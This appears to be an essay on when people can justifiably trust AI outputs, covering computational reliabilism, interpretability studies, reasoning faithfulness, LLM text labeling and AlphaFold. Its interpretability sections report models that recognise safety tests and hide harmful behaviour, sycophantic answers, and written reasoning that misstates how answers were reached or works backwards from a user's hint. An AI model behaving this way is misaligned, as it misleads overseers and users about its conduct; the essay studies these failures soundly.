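Durán and Formanek argue that people can justifiably believe the results of a simulation they can't check step by step, as long as the simulation is reliable. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is only luck.

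In Goldman's theory the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who considers a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that different models share.
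- A history of earlier successes and failures with the same techniques.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts in detail, while the other divided the population into groups linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of people infected was 5 to 10% higher in the group simulation. Because the researchers knew what each program assumed, they were able to trace this difference to the group simulation's assumption that people within a group mix evenly. When two chatbots give different populations for Lagos, nobody can trace the disagreement in this way. The researchers had also given both simulations the same starting conditions, so agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those.

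These four sources apply unevenly to language models. Testers can validate a model against known answers, but they can verify little, because no equation defines the right output for a prompt. Engineers can confirm only that the software runs the network correctly. Rival models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens robustness, and one version's history may not apply to the next. Experts can judge an answer in their own field, but they have no theory for predicting where the model will go wrong.

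### Rare but serious errors

A process can be reliable in Goldman's sense and still make mistakes, as long as they are few. Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that a single outrageous error can oblige people to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. He calls such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". For example, a face recognition program might identify hundreds of suspects correctly and then place an innocent man at the scene of a crime. Durán (2025) recounts the objection and tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

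Durán also discusses the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, it began to break up under the stress of leaving its planned course and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had tried to convert a 64-bit number for the horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most such an integer can hold. The engineers had reused this part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

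This error was rare only if one counts the Ariane 4 flights. Ariane 5 followed a different path, so the same software would probably have failed on every Ariane 5 flight. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, but anyone who compared the 16-bit limit with Ariane 5's velocity could have predicted the failure.

Humphreys's objection also has some force when conditions haven't changed. If a pharmacist says that insulin is an antibiotic, her colleagues will doubt her other answers, because nobody who knew the subject could make that mistake. The same mistake by a chatbot is harder to interpret. Language models sometimes fail on easy questions and succeed on hard ones, so the mistake may reveal little about the chatbot's other answers, but the user can't assume that it is isolated.

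Durán replies with four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising the judgment that an algorithm is reliable. The simplest is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, people may attribute it to bad luck and keep their opinion of the algorithm. Rerunning works for a stray hardware fault, but not for a language model that picks its tokens at random by design. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in one out of ten replies to a question. After one such reply, a rerun would look fine nine times in ten, and a hospital that blamed bad luck would leave the problem unfixed.

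Durán recommends suspending the judgment that a system is reliable when circumstances change. In effect, he is asking for AI systems to have rated operating conditions, as measuring instruments do. Face recognition, for example, may fail once people start wearing surgical masks, but users can rely on it again when the masks come off or the developers have adapted it.

Sometimes people rely on the wrong evidence from the start. Two researchers claimed that their network could tell criminals from other people by photographs of their faces, with about 95% accuracy. Durán objects that this figure came almost entirely from matching facial features between sets of photographs, with no concept of criminality behind it. He would require people to give up such evidence when better evidence becomes available, such as evidence based on theories of what causes crime. The researchers' claim lacks a theory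 of criminality, and knowing more about the network wouldn't supply one.

In other cases nobody has thought of the relevant evidence. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases, Durán relies on debate among doctors, scientists and others, who can overrule the earlier assessment. They might have cleared her by checking her medical history.

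Durán admits that these conditions probably won't cover every case. He is right that one terrible error needn't discredit everything an algorithm does, but people need some understanding of the mechanism to tell how far an error extends. The investigators of the Ariane 5 failure could find the faulty conversion and work out when it would fail, so they didn't need to distrust every other calculation. When a chatbot gives a made-up dose, its developers often can't find the cause, so they don't know which other answers have the same fault.

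The user of an instrument doesn't have to be the one who understands it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a police officer who uses a robot to explore a possible bomb laboratory and reads the radiation map it produces. The developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this may wrongly believe that a contaminated room is safe, while a better-trained colleague draws the right conclusion from the same map. Schmidt and Blatt therefore assess the reliability of the person and the system together, and require greater reliability when more is at stake.

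They expect most users to depend on certifiers, organizations that check such systems against recognized standards. Certifiers need a list of the system's main parts, how the parts work together, what problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. So computational reliabilism still has to answer some questions about the inside of the system. A developer could write such a list for a chatbot, but its most important part, the trained network, would be a single item that nobody could break down much further.

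### Drugs with no known mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone worked out how it acts, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. Theories have also misled doctors and researchers. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene would help prevent lung cancer, but in one trial people at high risk who took it with a form of vitamin A got more lung cancer than those who didn't.

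Even without a theory, a good trial is better evidence than a plausible theory that hasn't been tested. If an AI model has diagnosed a disease more accurately than the alternatives in a careful trial, a doctor has good reason to use it for that disease, even if nobody can explain its diagnoses.

The comparison with drugs depends on what the trial tested. In a drug trial, patients with a defined condition receive stated doses of a fixed substance, and researchers measure an outcome they chose in advance. The results support that use of the drug. When doctors prescribe it to patients unlike those in the trial, such as people with several diseases, they have weaker evidence and must rely more on judgment. The results of an aspirin trial will still apply next year because the molecule will be the same. The retina program can go through a similar trial if its developers stop changing it. A general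 chatbot has no defined patients, dose or outcome, so a trial of its answers to "health questions" would combine many different uses and provide little evidence about any one of them.

Even a good trial can miss rare harms. If a drug harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients in a trial is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Similarly, if pharmacists check 3,000 of a chatbot's replies and find no dangerous dose, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 dangerous replies in a million.

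Regulators collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug, and a hospital could do the same for a chatbot. The hospital could also use what pharmacists know about doses in place of a theory of the chatbot. An ordinary program could block any dose above the safe maximum, which would stop most tenfold overdoses whatever their cause. It would miss a dose ten times too small unless pharmacists also set a minimum.

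## What is known about how language models produce answers

A program can block a chatbot's excessive dose recommendations even if nobody understands the chatbot, because pharmacists understand doses. An engineer who knows how a platinum thermometer turns heat into digits can do more than block bad readings. She can work out when the thermometer will go wrong, such as when its cable is longer. She can also recognize faults such as a snapped wire, which stops the current, so the circuit can show an error message instead of a temperature.

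A theory of language models would likewise have to identify the internal process behind an answer, specify when that process gives right answers, and provide a way to tell when it has failed. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have found pieces of such a theory.

### Features and circuits

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers of the network change. Anyone with the weights can read these numbers, but a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to models having to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons.

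The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, train a second network to reproduce part of each layer's output. This network uses a much larger set of units, but only about a hundred are active at any token. The researchers call the units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, a feature that is active mainly in passages about Texas is labeled "Texas".

Researchers then trace how the features affect one another on a single prompt. One feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "Texas" feature contributes 1.5 to it. Removing the weakest contributions leaves a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer. A group of features that work together in this way is called a circuit.

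The diagram describes a substitute model built from features. In a test on a small model, with the easiest predictions excluded, the substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the substitute may still reach the same output by a different mechanism. They therefore treat the diagram as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or strengthening a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

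### Recalling a capital and adding two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favor Austin. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized the sentence would not have changed its answer this way. But the diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a right answer alone doesn't show how much the model relied on the intermediate step.

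When a language model added 36 and 59, one group of its features represented a sum near 92, while another represented a sum ending in 5, because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Unlike a test score, this finding gives a reason to expect that a fault in one feature would affect both sums and dates.

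The mechanism also suggests which mistakes to look for. If the last digit is 5 but the rough estimate is 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so the answer would be ten too low. An error of one would point to a fault in the features that compute the last digit. These predictions assume that no other pathway corrects the result, which can't be confirmed from the diagram.

### Declining and confabulating

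Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism directly relevant to confabulation. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it replied that it could find no record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that were active by default whenever a user asked something, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthened. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

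To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found internal signals of whether a model recognizes an athlete or a film, and showed that changing them affects whether it declines to answer. They found the signals in a base model, but these also affected the version trained for chat, which suggests that post-training used something the base model already had.

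This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough.

Testers can use this finding without looking inside a model. A test that asks only about invented people may make a chatbot look too good, because this mechanism works when a name is unfamiliar. Testers should also ask for obscure or nonexistent facts about famous people.

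However, this account is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although a simple version of the account predicts that it would. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so other parts of the model probably contribute.

### Signals that predict an error

A probe can provide a warning without anyone knowing the mechanism. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly before it has produced a single token. They recorded the activations at the end of each question and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer rightly and wrongly. The difference between the averages gives a direction,

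*w* = *μ*(right) − *μ*(wrong),

and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

The researchers set the probe's direction using trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with asking the model for its confidence and with programs that saw only the question's text. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance, the probe beat the best of these by 0.10 to 0.22 on the birth years of notable people and by 0.05 to 0.18 on the countries of cities. It also transferred to simple sums. On school mathematics word problems, its predictions were close to chance and the other methods also did poorly, and using more trivia questions to set the direction didn't help.

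A usable probe can be built from little data, but it may still be weak. *Correctness Is a Direction*, from October 2026, reports an AUROC of 0.693 for a direction fitted to only fifty examples. Such a probe could help a user decide which answers to check first, but a pharmacist could not safely leave the rest unchecked.

Transfer also fails on sycophantic answers, in which a model drops its original answer for the user's. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but they scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the information was present. But the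 researchers needed examples of sycophancy to find it, and a tester can't collect examples of a failure nobody has thought of. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites similar work in which probes trained on one task failed on others and improved when trained on more than 40 data sets.

Ying and colleagues also changed the activations. Moving them along directions specific to one kind of statement made the model favor correct answers more, while moving them along the most general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may therefore be a by-product of the model's calculations, like the warmth of a computer's case. A by-product can still be informative, but its relation to the answers may change when the model changes.

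### Words that a model has not output

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, a method for reading some of a model's intermediate steps as words. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's later output, and average this over a thousand prompts. They can then turn the activations at any point into a ranked list of the words those activations make more likely, now or later in the text.

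When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding activations could bring out harmful behavior that the test had not revealed. This strengthens the concern about models that can tell a test from real use, because changing the activations changed the behavior.

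Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a set of word-like representations in a model to the small part of a brain's activity that a person can describe and control. When these representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside this set, and the basic method for finding the representations detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so if it finds nothing relevant, that is poor evidence that nothing relevant is happening.

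### The model's own account

Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot will explain how it reached its answer if asked, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the features showed no such procedure. The model had learned to add and to describe addition from different pressures in training, and nothing forced its description to match its method.

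A model can also write out reasoning that it has worked backwards from a suggested answer. The researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and told it that a person had got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, and the features showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

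Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this in 12 open models by adding hints that pointed to a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some switches may have been due to chance. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would have been accurate.

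The result also depends heavily on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared Sonnet's verdicts with those of a method that searched for telltale phrases, then had three other models vote on the remaining cases.

| Hint | Phrases, then vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favors this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
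| Hidden data list this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Much of the disagreement is definitional uncertainty. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet was asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without its definition, just as a population figure for Lagos is hard to interpret without knowing which boundary was used.

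Even with the higher figures, users would miss some cases where a hint changed the answer. In an invented example, a hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions it in 24 of those cases and no others. Of the 76 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint, 6 still depend on it, or about 8%. Someone who reads only the final answers would miss more. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

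The problem also occurs without artificial hints. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others but "still not entirely faithful". Users can still check whether the written argument is sound, but they can't assume it records how the model reached its answer.

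### How much of the theory exists

Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they explained a quarter of the model's behavior, because they chose the prompts, judged for themselves what was satisfying, and captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing even in the successful diagrams. The method also leaves out how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on, an important step in some of the cases they studied.

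According to Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability research, researchers from five organizations have replicated and extended the approach, so it doesn't depend on one laboratory. But when Anthropic released its tools, it acknowledged that understanding of AI's inner workings lagged far behind progress in what AI can do. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method is only slight evidence that the model is safe.

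An error bound would require much more than a diagram. The thermometer's engineer can calculate the error that a longer cable will cause. To make a similar calculation for confabulated papers, we would need to know how active the "known answer" features become for every kind of name, how often the model lacks the fact in those cases, and what else could make it answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their cases show that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, which is not enough for this calculation.

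Researchers mapped the features a language model uses for addition over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. But a task this small hardly needs a theory, because anyone can measure the error rate by testing the model on all 10,000 sums.

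## Narrow tasks where an AI model can serve as an instrument

A researcher who uses a language model to sort 100,000 posts can check it by drawing some of the posts at random, having people sort them, and seeing how often the model agrees. This is almost as good as testing the model on every text it might have to sort, which nobody could do. Social scientists now use language models this way, and it is about as close as a language model comes to working like a laboratory instrument.

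### Labeling texts

Suppose a political scientist wants to know what share of the posts about a senator are offensive. She writes a codebook that defines "offensive" and gives rules for doubtful cases such as sarcasm. She keeps the model version, prompt and settings fixed while the model labels every post. Trained people use the same codebook to label a random sample of the posts, without seeing the model's labels.

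Assigning each post a label from a fixed list is a nominal examination, like determining blood groups. The post is in the prompt, so a different post can get a different label. The rated operating conditions can be stated in one sentence, for example posts in English about a particular senator from a particular six-month period.

The people's labels serve as the standards, so the procedure meets the calibration condition fairly well. But they are weaker standards than a certified reference material because people disagree. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between people was 0.71 on whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing, but only 0.26 on one set of politeness labels.

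Many researchers check less than the political scientist does. Desai, Card and Jacobs (*Validating LLMs in social science*, 2026) searched eight leading journals for papers from 2022 to September 2025 that used a language model to measure a social concept. They found 27 papers with 50 such tasks, nearly all of them labeling. For 8 tasks, the papers reported no validation. For 38 or 39 (the paper gives both figures), researchers compared the model's output with another measurement of the same concept. They used people's labels or survey answers in 30 tasks and another program's output in 16, sometimes both. In 8 tasks the other program was an off-the-shelf tool, and in 6 of those nobody had checked the tool on the task, which is like calibrating a thermometer against an uncalibrated one.

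The samples could also be very small. In one case, people had labeled 50 of 68,000 posts. If 2% of posts belong to some category, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, in which case the researcher would learn nothing about how well the model recognizes that category.

Some models refused to label certain texts. Desai and colleagues describe one paper that discarded posts that triggered a content filter, and another that repeated the request until the model produced a number. If a filter blocks mainly the worst posts, discarding them makes the debate look more polite than it was.

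### Correcting the count

Once the political scientist knows how often the model errs, she can correct its total. She needs two rates from the sample. Sensitivity is the share of offensive posts that the model labels offensive, and specificity is the share of inoffensive posts that it labels inoffensive. The model's count includes the offensive posts it catches and the inoffensive ones it wrongly flags, so

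observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In an invented example, the model labels 30% of the posts offensive, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected share is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75 = 26.7%. This correction is calibration in the technician's sense, because it turns an indication (30%) into an outcome (26.7%).

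The correction is accurate only if the two rates are accurate for the posts being measured. Suppose she uses the same model on posts about football, where fans insult one another affectionately, and its specificity falls to 0.80. If the model again labels 30% of posts offensive, the true share is 0.10 / 0.65 = 15.4%. If she used the old specificity, she would report 26.7%.

Errors that differ between groups are even worse for a study that compares those groups. Suppose 26.7% of men's posts and 26.7% of women's posts are offensive, but the model's specificity is 0.90 for men's posts and 0.80 for women's. The model will label 30% of the men's posts and 37.3% of the women's as offensive. If the researcher corrects both figures using a specificity of 0.90, she gets 26.7% and 36.4%, so the correction widens the false difference from about 7 points to about 10.

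*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) recounts a study in which four language models labeled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 labels devised by sociologists. For ten of the labels, the errors varied with who was speaking. For the label of low educational ambition, the errors differed enough between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that they could reverse the real pattern. A model trained on the sociologists' own labels had biased errors for only one of the 19, so the task itself wasn't too hard.

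Labeling therefore meets the condition of known errors for the texts people have sampled, and for each group they have sampled separately.

### Few human labels and many from a model

Researchers can also correct an estimate without assuming that error rates carry over from one set of texts to another. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a few human labels with many from a model. Count an offensive post as 1 and any other post as 0. The estimate of the true share is then

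average of the model's labels on the many posts + average of (human label − model label) on the few.

The second average measures the model's bias, and adding it removes that bias. Suppose the model labels 30% of 100,000 posts offensive. People label another 500 posts from the same source. In those 500, the model misses 20 offensive posts and wrongly flags 37, so it overcounts by 17, or 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is 30 − 3.4 = 26.6%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

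If she had used only the 500 human labels, the standard error would have been about 2 points. She would have needed about 860 human labels to get it down to 1.5, so the model's 100,000 labels reduce the error about as much as 360 extra human labels would. More labels from the model would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 500 human labels. If the model were wrong on 30% of posts, using its labels would raise the standard error to about 2.4 points, and she would do better to ignore them. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this as a weakness of the original method, and later versions let researchers give the model's labels less weight.

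Angelopoulos and colleagues assume nothing about the model's accuracy, but *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) lists two conditions for the method: both sets of texts must be random draws from the same population, and the model must be independent of the human-labeled set. The political scientist therefore can't revise her prompt until it does well on the 500 posts and then use the same 500 to measure its bias, because she would find less bias there than in the other posts. The method also treats the human labels as correct, and she needs new human labels when she moves on to football.

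### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Social scientists usually want to test a hypothesis, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 such hypotheses, first with people's labels and then with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts for each task.

Labels from GPT-4o, the best model, showed a statistically significant difference in 26% of the cases where people's labels showed none. Where people's labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With both kinds of case weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time. The smallest models' labels did so 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% expected from random labels. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

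Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A conclusion counts as wrong if people's labels put a result just inside the threshold for significance and the model's labels put it just outside, even though the two estimates may be nearly the same. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold, but they remained common far from it. On one task, even a model that scored 93% on a standard measure of labeling accuracy led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This could happen if its labeling errors varied between groups.

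A researcher could also choose a model and prompt to get a desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses where people's labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, and 68% of the real differences could be reversed. High figures are expected with at least 90 combinations per task, but a dishonest researcher could try that many and report only one, and readers couldn't tell. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choices in advance and report every combination they tried.

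Two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference brought false differences down to the intended rate, but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With few human labels, the evidence may be too weak to establish a difference, and the uncorrected analysis hides this, so the increase isn't necessarily a fault in the corrections. Even 100 human labels used alone gave false differences only about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

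### Right labels for the wrong reasons

Labeling hardly meets the condition that the user understands the mechanism. The political scientist knows what her codebook says, but not whether the model applies it. The model might label posts offensive because they contain swear words. If most offensive posts in her sample contain swear words and few others do, the model's labels will mostly match those of her labelers, but it will still miss polite insults.

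Pita argues that agreeing with people makes a model a reliable labeler but doesn't make its labels valid. In one of his examples, researchers had trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It had learned to answer yes whenever the sentences shared most of their words. On new examples where this shortcut gave the wrong answer, its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. The political scientist could run the same kind of test with polite insults and friendly swearing.

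Pita proposes dividing a concept into yes-or-no questions. To find posts that express care for others, for instance, the model would answer separately whether the post shows somebody suffering, whether that being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. It would quote a passage for each answer, and a published rule would combine the answers into a label. This turns part of a black box into separate modules, so researchers can trace an error to the question that caused it. But the quoted passage may not be what determined the model's answer, and Pita has yet to demonstrate the full method.

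The remaining condition, agreement between independent instruments, is hard to meet because the same cue can mislead both people and models. In another study that Pita recounts, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

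A model's labels need an outside check even when repeated runs agree. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model score 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation for how concerned each organization or person was about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient above 0.99. The respondents had also rated their own concern in a survey, but the model's scores correlated with those ratings at only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

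The model may have read everything correctly. The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was, so the two measured different things. Business associations expressed much more concern in their submissions than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't claim that the survey is the truer measure. But a researcher who used the model's scores in place of the survey would have been badly wrong, and she would have felt more confident in them because of the 0.99.

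### AlphaFold

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives the example of biologists who use predicted protein structures to supplement measured ones. The best-known source of such predictions is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and AlphaFold predicts from their sequence how the chain folds. AlphaFold is not a chatbot, and its target is far better defined than "offensive", because experimenters can use X-rays to determine the positions of the atoms in a protein crystal.

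AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score of up to 100, which estimates how accurate the structure is around that residue. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental structures in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, measuring errors in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

| Confidence score | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
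|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Two experiments on the same protein* | 0.3 Å | 5% |

About one residue in ten is in the wrong place by more than 2 Å even when AlphaFold's confidence is very high. For comparison, the bottom row shows that the same protein packed into two different crystals differs by that much at one residue in twenty, because proteins flex.

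The experimental structures could have been wrong where they disagreed with AlphaFold. To check, Terwilliger and colleagues used the X-ray data to compute 102 maps of where the electrons in each crystal were, without using the published structures. The maps did draw on AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias should have favored AlphaFold. The published structures still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 versus 0.56 for the predictions.

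Most of AlphaFold's errors, like a chatbot's, are small, but a few are much larger than a bell curve would predict. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the median error together with the share of residues that are badly wrong. AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score, and a user can look up both figures for residues with that score. A chatbot's user can't do the same for a dose. The scores matter because they vary so much between proteins. In this sample 86% of residues scored over 90, but among all human proteins only 36% do. Many of the low-scoring regions probably have no fixed shape to predict.

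The conditions of use are clear too. The version of AlphaFold that Terwilliger and colleagues tested did not account for drug molecules or metal ions bound to the protein, so a biologist knows to distrust its predictions where one binds. She can also test a prediction by changing a residue in the real protein and seeing whether the protein behaves as the predicted structure implies. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* lists this as one of several checks.

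It is still doubtful whether AlphaFold measures anything. Boge argues in *Models* that a device measures a system only if the system changes the device's state. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who adjusts a dial by hand so that it always matches the state of a system. The dial would be perfectly accurate but a poor measuring instrument. AlphaFold receives a sequence and never interacts with the folded molecule, so by this criterion it computes the structure rather than measuring it. Terwilliger and colleagues call its predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses", which seems right. Even if the predictions aren't measurements, they can be justified in the same way as an instrument's results, by comparison with standards.

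### Instruments with learned parts

Like an AI model, a platinum thermometer relies on inference, but an engineer chose the formula its chip uses to convert resistance into temperature. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, considers what changes when an instrument learns its conversion from data. The training data and the measure of error that training reduces become part of the measurement procedure. Calibration then covers only the kind of data used to calibrate the instrument, and two instruments with the same specification can give systematically different results because their makers trained them differently.

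This makes disagreement harder to interpret. Suppose one team's model labels 27% of posts as offensive and another's labels 35%. If two thermometers in the same bath differed like this, at least one would be faulty. The two models may instead have learned different meanings of "offensive", especially if neither team defined it. Desai and colleagues found that in 29 of the 50 tasks, researchers had not defined the concept being measured. Human labelers also have to interpret vague words, but the researcher can ask them what they took a word to mean and agree on a rule with them.

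Žliobaitė concludes that uncertainty about a learned instrument limits what people can infer from a result and also affects what counts as a result. This is convincing for offensiveness, where training may determine whether sarcasm counts as offensive. It is less convincing for AlphaFold, because the training data can make a prediction wrong but can't change what it would mean for an atom to be 2 Å out of place.

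Žliobaitė also warns against letting a confidence score replace judgment, particularly when the instrument's builders know little about the subject and its users know little about how it was trained. A biologist who sees a score of 85 still has to decide whether an error of about 1 Å matters. It hardly matters if she is comparing distantly related proteins whose structures differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it may ruin the result if she is fitting a drug into a pocket of the protein.

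### Asking the same model an open question

Suppose the political scientist finishes her study and asks the same model, with the same settings, whether political debate has become more offensive over the past ten years. The answer may be right, but her validation doesn't apply to it. The prompt no longer contains any posts, so the answer depends on what people had written about political debate by the time the model's training ended. The model may also use "offensive" in a different sense from the one in her codebook.

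She can't correct the answer either. The 3.4 points she subtracted were the model's average bias over one set of posts, and an explanation of ten years of politics has no such bias to subtract. She also can't estimate an error rate, because she has no set of such questions with agreed answers. A colleague would have no codebook to check the answer against.

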